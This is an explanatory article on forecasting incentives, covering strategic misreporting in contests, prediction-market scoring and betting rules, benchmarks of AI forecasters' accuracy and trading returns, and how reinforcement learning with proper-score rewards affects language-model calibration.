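Forecasters who expect to finish behind exaggerate because it makes their scores more variable, which gives them a better chance of having the highest score. A forecaster who is well ahead has the opposite incentive, so it shifts its report away from what it believes and toward its rivals' forecasts. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) call this hedging, in a narrower sense than Murphy's, and compare it to a sports team slowing the game down to protect its lead.

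In one example, a forecaster knows whether each event has a 90% or a 10% chance, while its rivals know nothing and report 50% for every event. If there are at least 32 events, the informed forecaster does better by reporting 70% and 30% than by reporting anything close to its beliefs.

Hedging lets the leader win even when the likelier outcome occurs less often. If the leader honestly reports 90% for the likelier outcome on every question, its average Brier score beats the rivals' 0.25 only if that outcome occurs on more than 70% of the questions. If it hedges by reporting 70%, that threshold falls to 60%. Hedging therefore wins whenever honesty would, and in some other cases too. It typically makes the victory smaller, but the margin doesn't affect the reward.

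Monroe and colleagues prove that, in this setting, almost honest reporting by everyone is never stable, however many questions there are. This contradicts the common belief that entrants have little reason to misreport when a contest has enough questions. But the leader gains very little from hedging. With 12 questions, hedging raises its chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%. With 32, an honest leader loses only about once in 1,200 contests, and hedging reduces this to about once in 180,000. In the longer contest, a leader that cared even slightly about its score would probably report something close to its belief. The result matters more to an organizer who wants to use the forecasts, because a leader that cared only about winning would shift every report by 20 points for this tiny gain.

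Two closely matched forecasters report more honestly. If each thinks it has a reasonable chance of winning but is unsure what the other will report, its chance of winning rises almost linearly with its score. Maximizing its chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximizing its score, and Monroe and colleagues prove that both forecasters will report close to their beliefs. This result doesn't extend easily to a large group of good forecasters, because each must beat the best of all the others. Each is then effectively behind, even if all are equally skilled, and has a reason to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues suggest revealing less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that entrants are less sure whether they are ahead or behind.

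### Reputation and contests

Forecasters can care about their reputation even when they aren't competing in a contest. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares the desire for a good reputation with the desire to win a contest, for people who forecast a number such as economic growth. Suppose everyone initially expects 2%, one forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and the two figures deserve equal weight. That forecaster's honest forecast is 3%.

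In the formulas, τ is the precision (1 divided by the variance) of the private evidence, and ν is the precision of the shared expectation. The two are equal in the example.

| What the forecaster wants | Weight on private evidence | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | τ/(τ + ν) = 0.5 | 3% |
| Reputation, if clients assume honesty | (τ/(τ + ν))² = 0.25 | 2.5% |
| To win a large contest | (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/2ν ≈ 0.62 | 3.24% |

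Clients judge a forecaster's talent by inferring its private evidence from its forecast and comparing that evidence with the outcome. The forecaster expects growth of 3%, so it wants clients to think its evidence pointed to 3%. It therefore reports 2.5%, which is what an honest forecaster with that evidence would report. This is a kind of herding toward the shared expectation, and it can happen without the forecaster seeing anyone else's forecast.

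The trick stops working once clients expect it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then don't reveal all their evidence in any stable outcome. They might, for example, convey only whether their evidence was above or below the shared expectation. Their forecasts are no longer biased toward 2%, but they are less informative than honest ones.

The direction of the bias also depends on the model's assumption that forecasters know no more about their own talent than their clients do. A forecaster who knows it is talented has a reason to exaggerate how far its view differs from the shared expectation, because talented forecasters' honest views tend to differ more. Forecasters report honestly if clients commit in advance to judging them by the size of their errors, which is what a published absolute score does.

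In a large contest, rivals' forecasts cluster around 2%. If a forecaster's honest forecast is 3%, moving slightly toward 4% barely lowers its chance of being right, because its probability distribution is nearly flat around its peak. But the move noticeably reduces the number of rivals it would have to share the prize with, so the forecaster has an incentive to report somewhat more than 3%.

Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which professional forecasters' high forecasts tended to be too high and their low ones too low, as the contest theory predicts. Forecasters who overrated their own evidence would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't establish their motive. The reputation theory has had mixed results in the laboratory. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) found that people who wanted to seem well informed were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain,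 as predicted, but it also found two patterns that standard theory does not predict. Real forecasters probably want both to win contests and to seem well informed, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines these motives in a single model.

### Can exaggeration improve the crowd's forecast?

An organizer who only wants an accurate average forecast may benefit from the exaggeration. In the growth example, suppose many forecasters have independent errors and growth turns out to be 4%. Their private evidence then averages 4%. If they are all honest, each gives half the weight to the shared expectation of 2%, so their average forecast is 3%. Averaging removes their individual errors but not the effect of the shared expectation. In a contest, they put more weight on their own evidence, which raises the average to 3.24%, closer to the truth.

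Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer make this argument in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013). Their 2011 slides of the same title give formulas for the size of the effect. If the shared information and each forecaster's private information are each worth one past observation of the quantity, competition reduces the crowd's mean squared error by 20% but increases each individual's error by a third. They warn that a firm running such a contest would defeat its own purpose if it then punished people for poor individual forecasts.

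The result assumes a very large crowd forecasting a number, a prize for the closest forecast, and forecasters who all understand the game and play it well. It also assumes that the organizer takes a simple average, and this assumption is the easiest to challenge. If honest forecasts average 3% and the organizer knows that everyone gave half the weight to the shared estimate of 2%, the organizer can double the average's distance from 2% and get exactly 4%. The organizer could also undo the exaggeration in a contest, but would need to know how each entrant had played.

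Witkowski and colleagues make this reply for probabilities. Methods that push the average forecast toward 0 or 1 consistently beat simple averaging in practice, and they can use honest reports. A simple average is also a weak baseline. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events in which prediction market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of people's forecasts.

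Exaggeration is harder to defend for probabilities than for quantities like growth, because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If forecasters who believe 80% and 90% both report 100%, no method of combining their reports can recover what they believed.

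## Does trading profit measure forecasting accuracy?

Trading profit measures forecasting accuracy if the market sets the size of each bet in the right way. On the largest exchanges, traders choose their own bets, so an accurate forecaster can lose money while an inaccurate one profits.

### A market that pays a difference score

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which profit is a difference score. Traders deal with a program, the market maker, which raises its price with every contract it sells. Under Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from q to p and waits for the outcome earns

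b(ln p − ln q) if the event happens, and b(ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q)) if it does not.

The constant b is a sum of money that sets how much it costs to move the price. Apart from this scale, the payment is the log score of the new price minus the log score of the old one. To produce it, the market maker counts the yes contracts (x) and no contracts (z) it has sold, and charges each trader the increase that their order causes in

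C = b ln(e^(x/b) + e^(z/b)).

Suppose b is $100, the price is 50 cents and a trader believes the event has a 70% chance. Moving the price to 70 cents takes about 85 contracts, which cost $51.08, or 60 cents each on average. The trader gains $33.65 if the event happens and loses $51.08 if it does not, for an expected profit of $8.23. Stopping at 60 cents would lower the expected profit to $6.07, and going on to 80 cents would lower it to $5.41.

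Each trader starts from the price the previous one left, so the intermediate prices cancel when the payments are added. If three traders move the price from 50 to 70, then to 60, then to 80 cents, and the event happens, together they earn $47, the same as one trader would have earned for moving it straight from 50 to 80. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) notes that the traders' total profit depends only on the first price, the last price and the outcome. The operator, who pays this profit, can therefore lose at most b ln 2, or $69, when the price starts at 50 cents.

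Honesty is the best strategy for someone who trades only once, because they cannot change the price they start from. Someone who can trade twice might do better by bluffing. Suppose the trader who believes the probability is 70% first pushes the price down to 30 cents, and a second trader treats the drop as new information and pushes the price to 20 cents. The first trader then buys until the price reaches 70 cents and expects to make $32.60 overall, about four times the profit from trading honestly.

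The guarantee also requires traders to keep trading until the price matches their belief. The AI agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) use Hanson's market maker, but each spends a share of its wealth equal to the gap between its stated confidence and the price. Their profits depend on the price after they trade, which may differ from their stated confidence.

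### When traders choose the stake

Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest prediction markets, use order books, in which traders post offers and the exchange matches them. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) explains that they do so because a market maker of Hanson's kind needs a subsidy for every question and cannot adjust its formula to news. Polymarket used such a market maker before switching to an order book. On an order book, the trader decides how many contracts to buy, and a small order hardly moves the price.

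Suppose a benchmark always buys one contract, a "yes" if the forecast is above the market price and a "no" if it is below. Profit is then a proper score, because an honest forecast picks the side with the higher expected profit. It is not strictly proper, because any other forecast on the same side of the price earns the same profit.

Letting the stake grow with the gap between forecast and price rewards exaggerated forecasts when the price is constant. Suppose a forecaster reports probability r and buys 2(r − q) contracts at a constant price q, where a negative number means a bet against the event. If y is the outcome (1 or 0), the profit is 2(r − q)(y − q). A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a profit of 2(r − q)(p − q), which rises with r if p is above the price and falls with r if p is below it. The report that maximizes expected profit is therefore 100% in the first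 case and 0% in the second.

A charge for large disagreements repairs this. Expanding the squares in the Brier margin, which is the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's, gives

(q − y)² − (r − y)² = 2(r − q)(y − q) − (r − q)².

The first term on the right is the trading profit and the second is the charge. For a belief of 70% and a price of 50 cents, the expected amounts in dollars are as follows.

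| Report | Profit on one contract | Profit on 2(r − q) contracts | Charge (r − q)² | Brier margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The charge equals what the trader would lose if the price rose evenly from q to r as they bought. The honest forecaster would then pay an average of 60 cents per contract for 0.4 contracts, gaining 16 cents if the event happens and losing 24 cents if it does not. A market maker based on the Brier score would impose this charge automatically, but an order book with plenty of offers at 50 cents would not.

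### Kelly betting

John Kelly's 1956 betting rule also makes honesty optimal, but it does so by changing what the trader tries to maximize. A Kelly bettor who gives an event a probability r, higher than its price q, spends a fraction (r − q)/(1 − q) of their wealth on it. Their wealth is then multiplied by r/q if the event happens and by (1 − r)/(1 − q) if it does not. The logarithms of these multipliers are ln r − ln q and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − q), so on every question the bettor's log wealth changes by exactly their log score minus the price's log score.

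Suppose a bettor with $100 correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens sells for 50 cents. The Kelly bet, which maximizes expected log wealth, is $40. It leaves the bettor with $140 or $60 and raises log wealth by 0.082 on average. Someone who bets as if the chance were 90% stakes $80, which doubles the expected profit from $16 to $32 but lowers log wealth by 0.071 on average. After 100 such bets, each staking 80% of their money, they would typically have less than a thousandth of it left. A leaderboard of dollars won in a few bets would therefore favor the exaggerator, even though the honest forecaster's wealth grows faster in the long run.

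Many traders bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount because their probabilities may be wrong. In this example, betting a quarter of it has the same effect as making the full Kelly bet on a forecast of 55%, which is a quarter of the way from the price to the trader's belief. The resulting profit understates how much the forecaster's own probability differs from the price.

### When accuracy guarantees a profit

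Gu and colleagues extend the Brier identity to every strictly proper score and to questions with any number of outcomes. Each score has a matching bet, which they call the proper bet. For the Brier score it is the 2(r − q) contracts above. Its expected profit is

score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is how much the forecaster's expected score exceeds the price's. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price, which is (r − q)² for the Brier score. The liquidity loss is what the forecaster loses because their own order moves the price. If the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss, a forecaster who beats the price on expected score also expects a profit. In Hanson's market, the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel, so the expected profit equals the score gap.

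Gu and colleagues also prove that no essentially different way of betting carries this guarantee. This result restricts bettors little on a single yes-or-no question, because a forecaster with a better expected Brier score than the price must be on the right side of it, and any bet on that side has a positive expected profit. Their examples of forecasters who are more accurate than the market but lose money have three outcomes. In one, the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%, the prices are 80, 10 and 10 cents, and the forecaster reports 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecast and the prices are both badly wrong, but the forecast has a slightly better Brier score. A Kelly bettor using this forecast would lose 28 cents per dollar on average, while the proper bet would make money. The example depends on measuring accuracy with the Brier score, because this forecaster has a worse log score than the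 market, and a Kelly bettor with a better expected log score than the market always has a positive expected profit.

An accurate forecaster can lose money over many questions, even when each question has only two outcomes. Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents. On nine of them, the forecaster gives 52% and the true probability is 45%. On the tenth, it gives 80%, which is exactly right. Its total expected Brier margin is +0.068, because the one large correction outweighs the nine small errors. But buying one of each contract loses 15 cents in total on average. The proper bets put most of the money on the tenth question and gain 16 cents in total on average.

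A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market price and still expect a profit, even on a single question. Suppose it says 90%, the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 60%. Its forecast is further from the truth than the price is, so its expected Brier margin is −0.08. It still expects to make 10 cents on each contract it buys, because the true probability is above the price. With the proper bet, its expected profit is the margin plus the divergence, or −0.08 + 0.16 = 0.08. Reporting 100% would raise that profit further, so profit from proper betting is not a proper score, despite the name.

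### What AI forecasts earned

Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on Kalshi markets, scores the same forecasts by accuracy and by the return on a fixed $1 bet per market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Returned per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
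| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market but still lost about 6% of its stakes. This is weak evidence of a gap between accuracy and profit, because the 0.003 difference in Brier score is well within the margin of error. Bets based on the market's own probabilities also lost 10%, so trading costs or overpriced contracts probably explain part of the models' losses. The models rank differently on accuracy and return, with Grok-4 second on accuracy but fourth of the five on return, but the returns are uncertain enough that this could be due to chance.

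Gu and colleagues applied several betting rules to 94,453 forecasts by 18 models and prompt variants (the latter marked B), using archived prices and assuming the bets would not affect them. More recent models do better, especially when the bets vary in size. With Brier-based bets, the return splits into a part from the score gap and a part from the divergence, both in percentage points.

| Model | From score gap | From divergence | Return |
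|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% |

All five entries that beat the market's score made money, but so did five of the thirteen that did not beat it. Of those five, only GPT-5.5 (B) made enough to rule out a true return of zero. Even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 70% of the return came from the divergence, the cost that a market maker would have charged but the simulated exchange did not.

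Bet size mattered about as much as the forecasts did. With equal bets, Gemini 3.1 Pro's return would have been about 9% and Claude Fable 5's about 2%. Full Kelly betting wiped out both. That test may exaggerate the danger of Kelly's rule because it allowed bets with borrowed money, whereas a correctly calculated Kelly bet on a single contract never exceeds the bettor's wealth.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and let them choose their own bets. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. GLM-4.7 lost the least, though it won only 30.9% of the positions it held to the end, while a version of Grok 4.20 won 51.9% and lost 20.0%. Win rate is a poor measure of accuracy, since a trader who buys underpriced long shots will lose most of those bets, and the paper did not measure the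 models' calibration. The results therefore show that these models traded badly on Kalshi, but not how much of the loss came from bad forecasts. They are also weak evidence about other subjects, because weather markets made up 71–97% of each model's settled positions.

The same six models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket between 9 February and 9 March. One model never traded, and its return of zero was the best of the six.

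Gu and colleagues also ran a live test, in which Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 on Kalshi over 26 days in April and May 2026, a return of 80.3%, or 24.2% without the three best and three worst trades. The agent updated its forecasts every two hours and adjusted its positions as prices moved, so it could profit from predicting either the next price or the outcome. The test was meant to show that the method can make money on a small scale after real fees and spreads, and it did. It was too short and too small to establish how accurate the model was.

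### Is profit the harder and better test?

Profit is not a strictly harder test of forecasting ability than a score, because a forecaster can make money with a worse score than the market, as GPT-5.5 (B) did. Zhang and colleagues call profit "a strictly harder and more meaningful test of forecasting ability". They argue that buying a contract at 99 cents shows almost nothing, while buying at 20 cents and being right shows that the forecaster knew something the crowd did not. This is a good reason to compare forecasts with the price, but a difference score also does that.

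The Brier identity shows that luck need not affect profit more than it affects accuracy. The profit on 2(r − q) contracts and the Brier margin differ only by (r − q)², which doesn't depend on the outcome, so the two are equally noisy. Equal dollar bets are noisier at low prices, because $1 buys two contracts at 50 cents but nine at 11 cents. The University of Chicago's *Breaking new ground in machine learning and AI* presents one bet at 11 cents as a sign of strategic skill. The model o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning, and Toronto won. The bet paid nine times its stake, enough to cover eight lost bets of the same size. Confirming a true average return of 5% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 independent bets at 50 cents, but roughly 13,000 at 11 cents.

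Many bets are also not independent. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bet $1 every hour on the range of values that contained a model's latest economic forecast. GPT-5 made 1,423 such bets on US growth in a single period, and one data release settled all of them. In Prediction Arena, the Grok 4.20 account was up 15.5% on 6 February, then lost 9% in a few hours on 11 February when several related positions settled together. A contest that ended on 6 February would have recorded the 15.5% gain and left out this loss.

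Small corrections to the market price improve a forecaster's Brier score but earn nothing because of spreads and fees. If a yes contract costs 53 cents and a no contract costs 50, a forecaster who puts the probability between 50% and 53% has no profitable bet. Fees widen that range. In the live test by Gu and colleagues, fees came to $26, or 13% of the starting money.

Trading profit depends partly on liquidity. Only 236 of the 396 orders in that test were even partly filled, and a trader with $200,000 could not expect the same percentage return. A correct forecast earns nothing if the order is not filled, and Zhang and colleagues report that the exchange often rejected their models' orders because nobody was offering to trade at that price.

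The clearest evidence that profit measures more than forecasting comes from *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applied five betting policies to one archive of forecasts by its own trading system. The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would have scored. Betting $10 on each forecast lost 10.7%, while betting in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the market price lost 55.5%. A policy that skipped some trades and bet a quarter of the Kelly amount on the rest gained 15.9%. That gain is weak evidence that the policy works, because there were at most 58 trades, some of them on unresolved events and valued at current prices. But the same forecasts produced returns more than 70 percentage points apart, so a return is little evidence of forecasting accuracy unless the betting rule is fixed in advance.

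Traders can also profit without forecasting events. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a rule that used only patterns in past prices made money, mostly on a volatile Bitcoin market. An agent based on the small model GPT-4.1 nano lost heavily. A random trader lost less, mainly because it traded less.

Real trading does have one advantage over a score calculated from recorded prices, because somebody has to accept the bet. Gu and colleagues describe a contract on whether Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026. The recorded price was 98 cents, although market prices implied that more than three inches was likelier than more than two inches, which is impossible. Gemini 3's forecast was 22%, and it was right to be lower than the price. Its Brier margin over the recorded price on that one question was 0.91, as much as an honest forecaster with a 20-point edge expects to gain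 in total from 23 questions. The simulated bet against the rain, at 5 cents a contract, returned 1,900%. Only an actual order would have shown how many contracts anyone was willing to sell at that price.

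## What do language models learn when rewarded for accuracy alone?

A developer can train an AI forecaster without a betting rule by rewarding it with a proper score, which compares its forecasts with what happened. In published training runs, models rewarded this way mostly learn to state better calibrated probabilities, and they get somewhat better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. A proper score doesn't guarantee these improvements, because one common step in the training algorithm pushes forecasts toward 0% and 100% even when the reward is the Brier score.

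### The training loop

Developers need questions that have already resolved but whose answers the model doesn't know. To compare scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues built 8,041 such questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, each with a cutoff date for the news the model sees. The training environment in *FutureWorld* (2026) instead uses events that are still open. It stores each forecast and its reasoning, adds the reward once the event resolves, and then updates the model.

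Training on one question works as follows.

1. The model reads the question and the evidence and answers several times, often eight. It chooses its words partly at random, so its reasoning and its final probability vary.
2. Each forecast receives a proper score, such as the negative of its Brier score.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each forecast's score. The result is the forecast's advantage.
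4. The algorithm changes the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

The last step applies to everything the model wrote, including its reasoning and any search queries. A good score therefore reinforces all of that text, even though nobody has judged whether the reasoning was sound.

The best-known version of group-relative training is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems. The reward is still an absolute score, because the algorithm compares the model's attempts only with each other.

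### Subtracting the group's average

The advantage is a difference score of the kind Kilgour and Gerchak proposed, with the model's other answers as the rivals. Suppose the model gives G forecasts. Let Sᵢ be the score of forecast i and M the average score of the other G − 1. The group's average is (Sᵢ + (G − 1)M)/G, so the advantage is

Aᵢ = Sᵢ − (Sᵢ + (G − 1)M)/G = (1 − 1/G)(Sᵢ − M).

The factor 1 − 1/G is the same for every forecast and only makes the update smaller, by an eighth in a group of eight. The model samples its answers independently, so M doesn't depend on forecast i. If m is the expected score of a randomly sampled answer, a forecast of r has an expected advantage of

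(1 − 1/G)(E[S(r, X)] − m).

Since m is the same for every r, the best forecast after subtracting it is still the true probability given the evidence, as with any other difference score. Subtracting m doesn't change the average update either, because it would push the probabilities of all possible answers up or down equally, and they must still add up to 1. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *ALPHABET* for questions with any number of outcomes.

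The subtraction reduces noise. If an unlikely event happens, all eight forecasts may score badly, but the comparison still shows which did best.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so that every question produces updates of a similar size. This division breaks the incentive to report honest probabilities, because the spread of the scores depends on the outcome.

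Suppose an event has a 15% chance and the model samples two forecasts, 10% and 20%. Both are five percentage points off, so training should not favor either.

| | Event happens (15%) | Event does not happen (85%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 10% | −0.81 | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| Reward for 20% | −0.64 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| Advantage of 10% | −0.085 | +0.015 | 0 |
| Advantage of 10% after division | −1 | +1 | +0.70 |

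Before the division, one large loss for the 10% forecast offsets several small wins. Afterwards, every win and loss is the same size, so only their frequency matters. In a group of two, the division makes a proper score work like a forecasting contest that rewards only first place. The forecast nearer the more likely outcome wins 85% of the time, however far it overshoots the true probability. A forecast of 1% would also have an expected advantage of +0.70 against one of 10%, although its expected Brier score is worse (0.147 compared with 0.130).

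Larger groups reduce the distortion but don't remove it. Ye and colleagues show that, for very large groups, the update behaves as if each outcome's probability were divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. If the model's forecasts cluster around r, the standard deviation is r/(1 − r) times as large when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the division multiplies the event's odds by r/(1 − r).

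For a model that correctly says 15%, the odds of 0.176 shrink to 0.031, so training pushes its forecast toward a target of about 3%. When the forecast reaches 10%, the target is about 2%. The target stays below the forecast, so the forecast keeps falling toward zero. If the true chance is above 50%, the same process pushes the forecast toward 100%. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the ratio r/(1 − r) is the same for every smooth proper score.

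Ye and colleagues show that, with three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

### Experiments on the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, compared training with and without the division. They invented 20 types of event, each with its own fixed probability, and trained a toy model to forecast them with a log-score reward. After training with the division, the model forecast 1% for every type with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every type above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

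They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, the two versions were about equally good at picking the more likely outcome, so a developer who tracked only the share of correct predictions would have missed the problem.

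Ye and colleagues ran the test on real events, with a search agent based on the open model GLM-4.5-Air. They used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Training reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division was worse than no training. The gap widened during training, as expected from the feedback loop. Unusable answers in one run accounted for some of the gap, but a significant difference remained when Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts. Accuracy at picking the top outcome again did not differ significantly.

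### How much training helps

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each accompanied by earlier news headlines. They later added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated. They tested the model on 1,265 questions whose forecast dates came after the last training question had resolved.

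Standard GRPO produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers added penalties for both, which reduced the problem in the larger training run. They also tried ReMax, a similar method that subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide.

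| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The combined ReMax forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of o1, a much larger model. The GRPO version was also more accurate than o1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both trained models were still much less accurate than the market.

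The models still made money in simulated trading, which is sometimes possible even when forecasts are less accurate than the market price. The simulation bought one share on every question, betting on "yes" if the model's forecast was above the price and "no" if it was below, and added a cent for costs. ReMax made $52 on a total stake of $433, the GRPO version made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of ReMax's profit came from questions with a market probability between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Its forecasts on those questions probably did contain information that the prices lacked. But the untrained model also made a profit, and the simulation assumed that somebody would trade at the last quoted price, so stale prices may explain part of the gains.

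Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the larger open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and described the results in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic's research agents collected the evidence in advance. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might next occur and gave each a weight. The weighted scenarios determined the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. The reward was the Brier score, without the division.

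Training raised the model's average Metaculus Baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 on questions from a second-quarter 2025 tournament. That put it slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models. A forecaster who always answered 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Without the collected research and the scenario tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

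The comparison with other models may make the trained model look better than it is. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the tournament, so the outcomes of some training questions could have contained hints about the test questions. The other models didn't have this advantage, because Mantic chose ones whose knowledge ended before the tournament began.

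Mantic also found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, and suggested that this is because the Brier score has a maximum penalty. If an event happens, the log score penalizes a forecast of 0.1% ten times as much as a forecast of 50%, while the Brier score penalizes it only four times as much. A single unexpected outcome can therefore dominate a training update based on log scores.

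### Five proper scores, five different forecasters

All strictly proper scores give the best expected score to the same forecast, so in theory a model trained for long enough on enough data should learn the same thing from any of them. To test how much the choice matters in practice, Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions with five different rewards, keeping the other settings the same, and tested each version on 965 other questions.

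Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which has a similar shape to the Brier score, and two scores from the beta family, which lets the designer choose where in the probability range to penalize errors most. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
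| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly, but Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration. That makes sense because Beta(8,8) puts little weight on errors far from 50%, and only 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes", so many forecasts should have been low.

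The log and Brier scores also weight errors differently. Suppose a model forecasts 12% when the true probability is 2%, and 60% when it is 50%. Each error raises the expected Brier loss by 0.01, but the first raises the expected log loss by 0.070 nats and the second by 0.020. A model with limited training can't correct every error, and the log score rewards correcting the first more than the second. All proper scores have the same optimum, but training stops before models reach it, so the choice of score affects which errors remain.

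Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to split each improvement into lower bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), more information (a closer link between forecasts and outcomes) and less noise (random variation in the forecasts). The Brier-trained model gained more from information but less from reduced noise than the log-trained model did.

Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 versus 0.1662), but the gap is too small to justify choosing one reward over the other. The difference in information and noise persisted, and the log-trained models were better calibrated on average. A developer who plans to average many forecasts might therefore prefer the Brier reward, because averaging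 removes noise but cannot add information.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on open-ended questions, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gave one answer and its confidence c that the answer was right. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, because c had no effect on the reward. They also tried a version of the Brier score that gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. Used alone, this score discouraged the model from exploring possible answers to hard questions, since a correct answer given with 2% confidence gets a reward of only about 0.04 and training hardly reinforces it. Chandak and colleagues therefore added the two rewards together. The accuracy reward doesn't depend on c, so the expected reward for any given answer is still highest when c equals the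 probability that the answer is right.

### Better evidence or better judgment?

An agent that searches for its own evidence can improve by finding better articles or by drawing better conclusions from them. Ye and colleagues measured both kinds of improvement in GLM-4.5-Air, which they trained on 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecasts on several dates for each event. On later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624, but its log score was still about 0.4 nats worse than the crowd's.

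The researchers then saved the articles that the trained and untrained versions had found, and asked several models to forecast from each set without searching. The trained version's articles improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. Even with no articles, the trained version scored 0.035 better, which suggests it had learned general habits that help on many questions.

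One such habit is probably giving lower probabilities. In the five-score comparison, the trained models used low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, and lower bias was the largest estimated source of improvement under every reward. A simple statistical correction to the untrained model's forecasts might achieve some of the same improvement with far less computing power. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for comparing the two approaches with equal data and computing power.

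### Noisy outcomes and long training

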